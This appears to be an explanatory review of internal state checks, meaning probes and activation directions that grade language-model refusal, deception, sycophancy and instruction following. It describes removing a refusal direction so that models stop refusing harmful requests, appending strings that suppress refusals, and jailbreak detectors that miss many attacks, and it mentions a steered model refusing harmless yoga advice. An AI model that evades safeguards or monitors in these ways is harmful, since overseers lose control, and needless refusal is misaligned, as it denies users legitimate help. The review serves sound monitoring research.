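# Using a model's internal state to judge success on open-ended tasks

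## What is an internal state check, and why use one?

A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it produces text. Most evaluations grade only the text. An internal state check instead counts a response as a success or a failure based on whether the activations show a condition that the task requires, such as refusing a dangerous request or following the user's instructions, or one that it forbids, such as deceiving the user. This approach is most appealing when the text is hard to grade.

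*Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml et al., 2025) opens with the example of a user with bad knees who asks for a warm-up plan that avoids knee-intensive exercises. Thousands of different plans would do. A physiotherapist could probably tell a good plan from a bad one, but physiotherapists are expensive. A program that searches for "squat" and "lunge" would fail a plan that tells the user to skip those exercises, and pass one that recommends duck walks, which involve walking in a squat. Another option is to look at the probability the model gives to the first word of its reply, but safe and dangerous plans can both begin with "Here". An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's output, could also assess the plan, but it might overlook one harmful exercise among eleven sensible ones.

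Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, call a behaviour open-ended when many different answers to the same query would be satisfactory and nobody can verify the behaviour easily and automatically without an LLM judge. For example, the request "Write me a CV, in lower case only" has many acceptable answers, but a one-line program can check the lower case, so that instruction is not open-ended even though the quality of the CV is.

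### How output graders go wrong

An output grader scores the text itself. It can be string matching, some other program, a human or an LLM judge. The best data on string matching come from refusals, where researchers have long searched responses for stock phrases like "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) ran such a list over 200 responses to cybersecurity questions and got a refusal rate of 50%, while three human annotators found 35%. The list includes "potentially harmful", so a warm-up plan that called deep squats potentially harmful would count as a refusal. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals that human annotators had identified, mostly because the models declined in indirect language. Since string matching can overcount refusals in one dataset and undercount them in another, no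 fixed correction will make it accurate.

String matching works better in some cases. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that it agreed with the human consensus on 90% of responses to a set of unsafe requests and harmless lookalikes. Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025), in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*, scored free-form answers using word statistics and keyword rules (an answer about superconductivity should mention temperature, resistance, zero and magnetism). Their scores correlate strongly with GPT-4o's grades, but the answers are about 100 Japanese characters long and the right content is predictable. For longer answers, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, note that overlap with a reference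 text tracks human preferences poorly, because readers care about qualities such as clarity and relevance that no list of words captures.

First-token probabilities come from the model rather than from somebody's phrase list, but there are reasons to doubt them too. They were popular for multiple-choice tests, where the first token ought to be the letter of the answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the letter with the highest first-token probability against the model's written answer. For one chat model, Llama-2-7B, the two differed on 66% of opinion questions under the loosest prompt, partly because the model often began with a pleasantry or refused to answer. More recently, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) forced a model to begin its solutions to school maths problems with its twentieth most likely first token, which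 was about 50,000 times less likely than its top choice. The model still got 85.4% of the problems right, against 87.7% with the top choice. Kim and No could make this comparison because maths answers can be checked. If the first token carries so little information about success in maths, a warm-up plan seems unlikely to carry much more.

That leaves LLM judges, for which the recent evidence is mixed. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. It compared judges' verdicts with those of experts on research reports, surveys, stories and other outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens (words or pieces of words). The best combination of model and prompt matched the experts 67% of the time, and the mean over all 32 combinations was 56%. Guessing on a pair would give 50%. In one case, a user asked how to simulate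 an electric field around a molecule of uncertain orientation. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. The judge gave it 9.26, and the human gave it 5.87. The order of the outputs also affected the verdicts. When Chen and colleagues swapped two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its earlier preference on 79% of pairs, though Kimi-K2.6 did so on only 11%.

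*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a similar weakness on a Polish legal qualifying exam. The LLM examiner overvalued style and length, and it sometimes rated fatally flawed answers as near passing.

LLM judges have done much better in other studies. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), the judge used detailed rubrics, making around 300 separate judgments per report in the sample that humans checked. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.83 with experts' assessments of 72 research reports (1 would mean identical rankings). *InsightPro* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with three human experts on 72 research ideas. The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with one another's at 0.57. The exception was soundness, where the experts agreed with one another least and the judge agreed with them even less. So a strong judge may already be about as good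 as one more expert for some purposes, and it would be wrong to justify internal state checks by claiming that LLM judges don't work.

The figure of 0.57 is also a problem in itself. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three sets of human ratings of software texts. In one set, six people rated how well short messages described code changes, and all six gave the same score for only 8.5% of messages. The paper argues that a single correct rating may not exist for subjective criteria like these. (It also found that the best judges from the original studies agreed with the pooled human ratings less well than a held-out human did, and that newer models such as GPT-5.5 brought no consistent gain.) This problem affects internal state checks as much as judges, because anyone who builds or tests a check needs reference labels, the labels treated as correct,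 and reading activations does not determine what those labels should be.

LLM judges do much better when the question is narrow. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), an LLM judge was 94% accurate on individual facts inside long answers. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), when two LLM judges agreed on whether a response was a refusal, their verdict matched a human reader's for 81 of 89 responses, in a sample deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Whether a model refused is a narrow question, and internal state checks usually answer narrow questions too. A refusal check should therefore be compared with a competent judge that has a clear rubric for refusal, not with the same judge's poor performance on a 9,000-token report. The case for reading activations then has to rest on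 something other than the judge's inaccuracy, which might be cost, the chance to get a reading before the model has written anything, or the possibility that the text conceals what one wants to detect.

### Activations, directions and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a vector for each one, typically a list of several thousand numbers, which it updates through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute a result, then adds that result to the vector. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. "Activations" is a broader term for the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token as it processes or generates text. Most of the checks discussed below use activations from the residual stream, taken at a chosen layer and one or more tokens.

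A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the model's activations. Joad and colleagues, for example, get a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for prompts that call for a refusal. One can then estimate how strongly the property is present in a new activation by measuring how far the activation extends along the direction.

With three numbers in place of several thousand, the arithmetic fits on a line. Let the refusal direction be $r=(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, which has length 1, and let the activation at some token be $x=(2,\ 1,\ 7)$. The projection of $x$ onto $r$ is

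$$x\cdot r = 2\times 0.6 + 1\times 0.8 + 7\times 0 = 2.0.$$

A different prompt might give $x'=(-1,\ 0.5,\ 7)$, so $x'\cdot r=-0.6+0.4+0=-0.2$. On this reading, the model is closer to refusing in the first case than in the second. The 7 is the largest number in both activations but has no effect on either score. A projection discards everything that doesn't lie along the chosen direction, which makes it simple but also means it can miss things. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) defines its signal as a readout along a named direction, not as a hidden variable that exists independently of that direction.

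A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled activations to predict a property such as "refusing" or "deceptive". The commonest kind, a linear probe, does the same multiplication with learned weights $w$, adds an offset $b$, and squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

If the weights equaled $r$ and the offset were $-1$, the two activations above would get scores of 0.73 and 0.23. Some probes combine the activations of many tokens.

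The usual measure of how well a probe separates two classes is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two refusals score 2.0 and 0.4, and two compliant answers score 0.9 and $-0.2$. Of the four ways to pair a refusal with a compliant answer, the refusal scores higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking, so turning scores into verdicts still requires choosing a threshold. A probe with an excellent AUROC will misgrade many responses if the threshold is in the wrong place.

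### Representing a property, being in a state, and succeeding

An internal state check is a rule that judges whether a response succeeded by its direction score or probe score instead of its text. In the toy example, the rule might be "score above 1 means the model refused". Going from that rule to "score above 1 means the model did the right thing" involves three different claims, which are easy to overlook.

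The weakest claim is that the model represents the property, meaning that information about it can be decoded from the activations. A model summarising a transcript in which another assistant refuses a request will very likely represent refusal, even though it is not refusing anything itself. Prasad and colleagues make a related distinction. A probe that predicts a concept across contexts is evidence that the activations contain information about the concept. There are grounds to say that the model uses this information only if changing that part of the activations systematically changes the model's behaviour.

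A stronger claim is that the model is in the state, meaning that it is itself refusing or following the instruction in the response it is now writing. A further claim is that the output succeeded. People use internal state checks because these last two claims are usually true together, but a model can be in the state and still fail, or succeed without being in it.

A model can be in the right state and still fail. For example, it might be trying to spare the user's knees but include an exercise that it wrongly treats as gentle. Using simple instructions that a program can check, Heo and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that separates responses that follow an instruction from those that don't. They then steered the model by adding a vector along that direction to its activations while it ran. Mistral-7B's success rate rose from 58% to 64%, so more than a third of its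 responses still broke the instruction. Being in the state may not be enough for success, or the direction may only correlate with the state, so that steering never put the model into it. The success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

A model can also succeed without the state. A model that ignored the remark about knees could still produce a harmless plan if it happened to pick arm circles. In a real example, Joad and colleagues took a refusal direction derived from safety prompts and removed it from the activations at every layer, by subtracting each vector's component along that direction. (In the toy example this turns $(2,\ 1,\ 7)$ into $(0.8,\ -0.6,\ 7)$, whose projection onto $r$ is zero.) Refusals of some kinds of harmful request disappeared. But Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, still declined 45% of a set of requests that treated it as though it were human,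 all of which it had declined before the operation. Declining was the right response to those requests, and a check that read the safety direction would have marked every one of those refusals as a failure. The two sorts of refusal look much the same in text, but the directions that Joad and colleagues found for them in the activations have a cosine similarity of only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean perpendicular ones.

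### What people use the checks for

The simplest use of an internal state check is to score an evaluation. The evaluator runs the model on a set of prompts and reports the share of responses whose score falls on the passing side of the threshold.

In interpretability experiments, a check can also supply the single number that researchers trace back from to find which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Standard tracing methods take that number from a one-token answer, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) had to adapt them position by position to handle a longer reply. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) instead traces back from the component of the activations along a refusal or sycophancy direction.

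A check can also serve as a reward in training. For example, Prasad and colleagues used probe scores to train a model to make fewer false claims.

Some of these uses require more from the check than others. A tracing experiment can use a number defined by the direction, as long as the researcher describes the result as a finding about that direction. Scoring and training both use the number as a proxy for success, so they go wrong whenever the model's internal state doesn't match whether it actually succeeded.

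## How is a check built and read during free-form generation?

To build a check, a researcher first needs examples of the model in the target state and examples of it outside that state. The two groups should differ in as little else as possible, because the direction or probe may capture any other difference. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, made their deception examples from 306 true statements. Each statement appears twice as the start of an assistant's reply, with its last five words cut off so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. In one version the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) describes the assistant as honest, and in the other as deceptive. The assistant's words are the same in both versions, and Bajwa and Poesio used only the activations on those words. If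 they had included the system prompt, a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting the word "deceptive".

Many properties don't allow such tidy pairs. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted a probe for conversations that could lead to serious harm, so they asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes requests. The first requests relied too much on certain words, so they had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write requests in different tones, lengths and languages. They also threw out examples whose label was obvious from words like "trivial". Bajwa and Poesio guarded against a similar shortcut in their examples of sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that only detects agreement gets those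 examples wrong.

Sometimes the target state is so rare that there are only a few positive examples to train on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this case with spam and honesty. With one to ten positives, probes trained on many negatives did better on average than probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Adding positives written by a language model could help about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse.

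Free-form answers also need to be labelled. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long factual answers, then had Claude search the web and mark each name, date or citation as supported or made up. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test on passages with planted errors, the method missed about a fifth of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered items. A probe trained on such labels learns to reproduce them, including some of the mistakes.

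### Fitting a direction or a probe

The next step is to run every example through the model and save the activations at a chosen layer, without changing the model. If the model is already running, applying a probe to these activations adds very little computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the simplest probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model needs about 140 billion.

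The simplest thing to fit is the difference in means, the method behind the refusal direction described earlier. With $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ as the average activations inside and outside the target state, the direction and the projection score of a new activation $x$ are

$$d=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad s(x)=\frac{d\cdot x}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the length of $d$ only sets the units. If the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share.

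A logistic probe is the linear probe described earlier, with output $p=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)})$. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for examples in the target state and 0 for the rest. The last term discourages large weights, which matters because a vector of several thousand numbers offers plenty of ways to fit a few hundred examples by accident.

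Difference in means and logistic regression can give quite different directions, even on perfect data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*, and a version of their argument works in two dimensions. Suppose that truth moves an activation by $(1,0)$ and falsehood moves it by $(-1,0)$, while formality, which is unrelated to truth, moves it by varying amounts along $(1,1)$. Suppose also that true and false statements are equally formal on average. Formality then cancels out of the difference in means, which points along $(1,0)$. This is the direction in which the model represents truth, but projecting onto it classifies statements poorly because a formal falsehood can score higher than an informal truth. Logistic regression finds $(1,-1)$, which differs from the truth direction but separates the statements perfectly, because $(1,1)\cdot(1,-1)=0$ and formality therefore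 has no effect on the score.

A logistic probe is usually better for sorting responses that resemble the training data, and a difference in means is usually better for steering or for tracing a behaviour back through the network. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also predicts that logistic regression will separate the classes better when their averages are a poor guide to where they differ. To test steering, Marks and Tegmark added each kind of direction to the activations of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B. With directions fitted on statements about cities, the difference in means closed 77% of the gap between how the model labelled false statements and how it labelled true ones, compared with 13% for the logistic direction. In the 70B version the figures were 58% and 55%, so the advantage may shrink in larger models.

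The methods are also more closely related than they look. Marks and Tegmark show that if there is enough data and both classes have the same spread, multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix gives the logistic direction. This multiplication reduces the weight of directions where the examples vary a lot. The rule of thumb also has exceptions. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on unfamiliar data, a logistic probe was best at detecting high-stakes conversations (AUROC 0.774, against 0.737 for the corresponding difference in means), but a difference in means was best at detecting sycophancy (0.879).

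### Choosing a layer and a token

The best layer depends on the property being detected. Bajwa and Poesio tried all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B using five-fold cross-validation. They split the training examples into five parts, fitted a direction on four and measured AUROC on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test set once. They kept both members of a pair in the same part so that no test example had a near-copy in the four parts used for fitting. The best layers were 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the model computes more complex properties in later layers, which seems plausible but rests on three cases.

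The best of 32 layers will score well partly by luck, and more so if the researcher also tries several token positions, so the final test needs examples that played no part in choosing the layer or position. Those examples should also differ from the training set. Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes scored 0.885 to 0.996 on held-out examples of the same kind as their GPT-4o-written training data, but their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on real conversations.

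With free-form text, an evaluator must also choose when to read the activations. One option is to read them at the last tokens of the prompt, before the model has written anything. These tokens are often fixed markers that mark the end of the user's message. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) searched over these tokens as well as over layers to predict whether a model would solve a problem. A reading at this point comes early enough to stop a bad response, but it can only predict what the model will do. For example, a model may start to write a warm-up plan and then decline to continue halfway through.

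Reading at every token catches such changes. In an ordinary language model, each activation depends only on the text up to that token, so the scores show how the reading changes as the text is written. Obeso and colleagues apply a logistic probe to every token as the model writes. They score each name or date by its highest-scoring token because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits of the year in "born in 2002".

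The remaining option is to read the activation at the last token, when the whole reply is available, but that one activation has to summarise everything. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each activation holds only a compressed and filtered version of the earlier text, so combining many of them can recover information that no single one retains.

A check's training examples should resemble the text it will be used on. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained on short answers performed worse on long text than those trained on long answers.

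### Combining token scores

A reply of 500 tokens gives 500 scores, and the evaluator needs one verdict. If $s_i$ is the score at token $i$ of $n$, three common ways to combine them are

$$s_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_i s_i,\qquad s_{\text{max}}=\max_i s_i,\qquad s_{\text{att}}=\sum_i a_i s_i,\quad a_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j}}.$$

The third is learned attention. Training fits the vector $q$ along with the probe, and $q$ determines how much weight each token gets.

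Here is an invented reply of eight tokens, with a threshold of 0.5:

$$0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.0$$

The mean is 0.2, which is below the threshold, and the maximum is 0.9, which is well above it. Attention could give a result on either side, depending on the weights. If it put 70% of its weight on the fifth token and spread the rest evenly, the result would be 0.66.

Whether to use the maximum or the mean of the token scores depends on what the probe detects. If it detects fabrication and the fifth token is the name of a physiotherapist who doesn't exist, the maximum gives the right verdict, because one made-up expert is enough to spoil the answer. If it detects refusal and the fifth token is the "can't" in "I can't recommend deep squats", inside an otherwise helpful warm-up plan, the mean gives the right verdict, because the model hasn't refused the request.

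Choosing between the average and the maximum token score is harder for long replies. Averaging dilutes a short lapse, while taking the maximum gives every extra token another chance to cause a false alarm. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a stray high score, the maximum would wrongly flag about 10% of 100-token replies and 63% of 1,000-token replies. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real false-alarm rate would rise more slowly with length.

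Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, when they trained probes to find requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained on short prompts and tested on some that were hundreds of thousands of tokens long, with the harmful request buried in computer code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless long prompts. When they took the maximum of a moving average instead, the probe missed only 1.7% but wrongly flagged 13.6%. Their preferred design, which computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest, missed 3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. These tests used prompts, and few replies are nearly as long, but a short lapse in a long reply poses the same problem.

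On shorter texts, the best combining method depends on the property being detected. McKenzie and colleagues did best with attention and averaging-type methods, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Bajwa and Poesio's sycophantic and honest replies differ only near the end, where the assistant either repeats the user's mistake or corrects it. On these replies, probes that read only the last token did best and probes that averaged did worst. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared methods for detecting three themes in text. The last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content. So an evaluator should probably choose the combining method on held-out data, as with the layer.

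In another approach, Prasad and colleagues use one probe to locate stretches of text that make a checkable claim, then a second to estimate whether each claim is false. This suits a reply that mixes true and false claims, for which a single overall score would mean little.

### Setting a threshold

The combined score still needs a threshold. A common method is to choose a tolerable false positive rate, such as 5%, then score a large set of negative examples and set the threshold so that 5% of them score above it. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. They weighted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all of a chatbot's users are harmless.

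A high AUROC does not guarantee that an acceptable threshold exists. If every positive case outscores exactly 94% of the negatives, the AUROC is 0.94. But a threshold that only 5% of negatives exceed is higher than every positive score, so the check catches no positive cases.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. On one type of jailbreak against Llama-2, a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 caught 11% of attacks at a 5.4% false positive rate and all of them at 7.6%. AUROC averages over every possible false positive rate, including rates of 30% or 60% that nobody would accept, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a usable rate. A linear probe in the same study had a mean AUROC of 0.95 across twelve types of jailbreak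 on Llama-2, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 36% of attacks on average. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, also at a 1% false positive rate.

Even a tolerable false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when the target state is rare. Take 10,000 responses, of which 1% are in the state, and a check that catches 60% of those with a false positive rate of 2%:

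| | In the state | Not in the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 198 | 258 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 258 flags are right, or 23%. If 10% of the responses had been in the state, the same check would have produced 600 correct flags and 180 false ones, so 77% of its flags would have been right. Developers often test probes on sets in which half the examples are positive, and on such a set 97% of this check's flags would be right.

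An evaluator who only wants to know how common the state is might hope that the errors cancel out. They don't: the check flags 2.58% of responses, when the true figure is 1%. If both error rates are known, there is a simple correction, which is to subtract the false positive rate from the share flagged and divide by the difference between the catch rate and the false positive rate:

$$\frac{0.0258-0.02}{0.60-0.02}=0.01.$$

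This correction recovers the right answer, but when the state is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If the evaluator believed the rate was 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected estimate would be 0.14%, about a seventh of the true value.

### Calibration, and moving to new prompts

A logistic probe's output of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the model is in the state only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases scored near 0.8 are positive. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the probe ranks cases. Squaring every output would change 0.8 to 0.64 but leave the AUROC unchanged. This is why Prasad and colleagues check calibration after selecting their probes by AUROC.

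*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses Platt scaling to convert raw projection scores, which are not probabilities, into estimated probabilities. The method fits the curve $p=1/(1+e^{-(as+c)})$ to labelled examples, where $s$ is the score and $a$ and $c$ are adjustable. If $a$ is positive, a higher score always gives a higher probability, so the ranking doesn't change.

A probe that is well calibrated on one dataset may not be on another. Suppose a probe is calibrated on data that is half positive, and it gives a response a 0.9 probability of being positive, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of responses are positive in use and nothing else changes, the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Usually other things do change. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six datasets that were all half positive, and calibration still varied considerably, with particularly poor results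 on mental health texts. On most of the data, the probes also underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o, which supplied the reference labels.

A threshold set on one dataset can also give a much higher false positive rate on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false positives using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Across four models and two sets of user prompts, their linear probe wrongly flagged between 12% and 26%. Some deviation is normal because the threshold depends on only about ten of the 200 scores, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%. A more likely reason is that the probe had trained on other Dolly prompts and learned to give that style of prompt low scores. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) similarly reports that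 thresholds set for 5% false positives on one set of harmless prompts gave 27% to 31% on XSTest, whose safe prompts superficially resemble dangerous ones.

The remedy is to reset the threshold using negatives from the new setting. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, this brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, as it should for any scoring method, but it doesn't improve the scores themselves. At that rate, the methods compared caught between 6% and 86% of unsafe prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe on Llama-2 caught 95% of jailbreaks with the Dolly threshold, but only because the false positive rate was several times higher than intended. After they reset the threshold using real users' prompts, the probe caught 71%.

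For free-form replies, a different topic, a longer typical answer or a new version of the model is a reason to collect new negatives and measure the false positive rate again before trusting the old pass mark. Refitting the whole probe for every such change is more drastic and can make the check circular.

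## Can a refusal direction tell whether a model is refusing?

Most research on refusal directions builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For comparison, Arditi and colleagues used three measures based on the model's output. The gaps in these measures matter here because the researchers also used one of them to help choose the direction.

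### Measuring refusal from the output

The simplest measure counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". The second measure used Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to label responses as safe or unsafe.

These two measures sometimes disagree on responses from models altered to refuse less often. One model, asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, explained that the Earth is round. The response used none of the twelve phrases, so the list counted it as compliance, while Llama Guard 2 classified it as safe. Another model, asked how to make a bomb, gave something close to a recipe for a bath bomb, and its response received the same two labels. A third said that it could not help with breaking into a laboratory and then outlined how to do it, so the list counted a refusal and Llama Guard 2 classified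 the response as unsafe. The phrase list therefore misses cases where a model does something other than what was asked without saying so, and it counts refusals that the model goes on to abandon. The safety classifier can't distinguish a refusal from a harmless answer or a failed attempt at a harmful one.

The third measure needs only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. For each family of models, Arditi and colleagues chose a small set $T$ of tokens that usually begin its refusals. If $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, the measure is the log-odds that the reply begins with one of them:

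$$m=\log\frac{P}{1-P},\qquad P=\sum_{t\in T}p_t.$$

For the Qwen models, $T$ contains "I" (as in "I'm sorry") and "As" (as in "As an AI"). If these have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05, then $P=0.9$ and $m=\log 9\approx 2.2$. If their probabilities add up to 0.02, then $m\approx -3.9$. When $m=0$, the response is equally likely to start with a token in $T$ or with one outside it.

The log-odds take little computation, and they show small changes in a model's tendency to refuse that a yes-or-no count would miss. *Steering to Say No* (2026) still uses them for this reason, with models that process images as well as text. But for the Gemma models $T$ contains only "I", which begins "I'd be happy to help" as well as "I cannot". The first token is even less informative for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Phrase lists also work less well on these models, as *Beyond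 a Single Direction* (2026) found with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Graders that read the whole response have since become quite good at this task. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) defines a refusal as any response containing a sentence in which the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. Warnings don't count, but a refusal followed by the requested content does. The paper compares several graders on 2,250 human-labeled responses. The best, GuardReasoner-8B, agreed with the labels on 95.1% of responses, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.9%. The LLM judge in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) matched humans on 92.5% of 600 examples and tended to label too many responses as refusals. Such labels are accurate enough to test a refusal direction, although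 they can't be used to decide whether a refusal that the model later abandons should count.

### How the direction was chosen, and how well it tracks refusals

Arditi and colleagues calculated the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They repeated this at every layer and at each template token between the user's instruction and the model's reply, and treated each result as a candidate direction. They then measured how adding or removing each candidate changed the log-odds of refusal on a separate set of prompts. The chosen direction had to control refusal both when added and when removed, while leaving the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only represent a word like "I". The chosen directions came from layers between about 26% and 78% of the way through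 the network.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" found one direction in each of 13 models that mediates refusal, meaning that removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B normally listed three benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added it declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

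This selection process picks a direction for its effect on the model, and such a direction may not be a good gauge of refusal, as in the earlier example of truth and formality. The process also relies on the log-odds, so a candidate can do well by changing the probability of "I". These models refused nearly all the harmful requests and very few of the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect refusal, harmfulness or a mixture. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

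One of their experiments suggests that the reading follows the model's behaviour more than the content of the request. They took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refused and appended a string of characters designed to stop it from refusing. The activations at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction without the string, but looked like those for harmless instructions once it was added. A random string of the same length had little effect. The requests were equally harmful in all three conditions, so a pure harm detector should have given the same reading. However, this experiment used only one model and one such string.

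Zhang and colleagues tested the relationship in eight newer models. They appended a harm word such as "bomb" or a neutral word such as "garden" to each of 96 prompts, and averaged the difference in activations just before the reply to get a direction. They then inserted other harm words into 136 new prompts, where they had no role in the request, and sampled ten replies to each version. The further a word moved the activations along the direction, the more the refusal rate tended to rise. The rank correlation was 0.77 in Qwen3.5-9B but only 0.32 in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Some of the scatter must come from estimating each refusal rate from ten replies, but a correlation of 0.32 is far too weak to justify grading individual responses by where the activations fall along the direction.

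The format of the question also matters. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared open-ended and multiple-choice versions of questions about hazardous knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations pointed more strongly along the refusal direction for the open-ended questions that the model refused than for the multiple-choice ones, but in Qwen3-8B the difference was close to zero. A threshold set on multiple-choice questions may therefore be wrong for free-form writing, even on the same subject.

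### Using the reading as the measure of success

The experiments so far used the model's output as the final measure of refusal. A short follow-up project on Gemma-2-2b-it used the internal reading as its main measure. The researchers wanted to know what in a request leads the model to refuse. They found a refusal direction by the method above, then defined a refusal metric $R$ as the projection of the model's layer-15 activation at the last prompt token onto that direction.

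The next step was to calculate the gradient of $R$ with respect to the activations at layer 5, which measures how quickly $R$ would change if each activation were changed slightly. A yes-or-no verdict on the finished text has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the activations usually leaves the verdict the same. The log-odds do have one, but it would identify whatever makes the model output "I".

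A list of thousands of rates is hard to interpret, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, chosen from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction $d_i$, and many of them correspond to recognisable topics. The researchers scored each feature by

$$d_i\cdot\nabla_x R,$$

where $\nabla_x R$ is the gradient, and added up the scores over the tokens of the prompt. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, the gradient at some token was $(0.5,\ -0.2)$ and a feature's direction was $(0.8,\ 0.6)$. The score would be $0.40-0.12=0.28$, so adding a small amount of the feature would raise $R$ by about 0.28 times that amount.

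They tried this on three requests, all of which the model answered normally: to develop a strategy for hugging a person, to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and to get a client to transfer payment for a service. The high-scoring features included sexual content for the first request, infectious disease for the second and scams for the third. For the hugging request, the features with the most negative scores included greetings and friendly gestures, which fits a harmless reading of the request.

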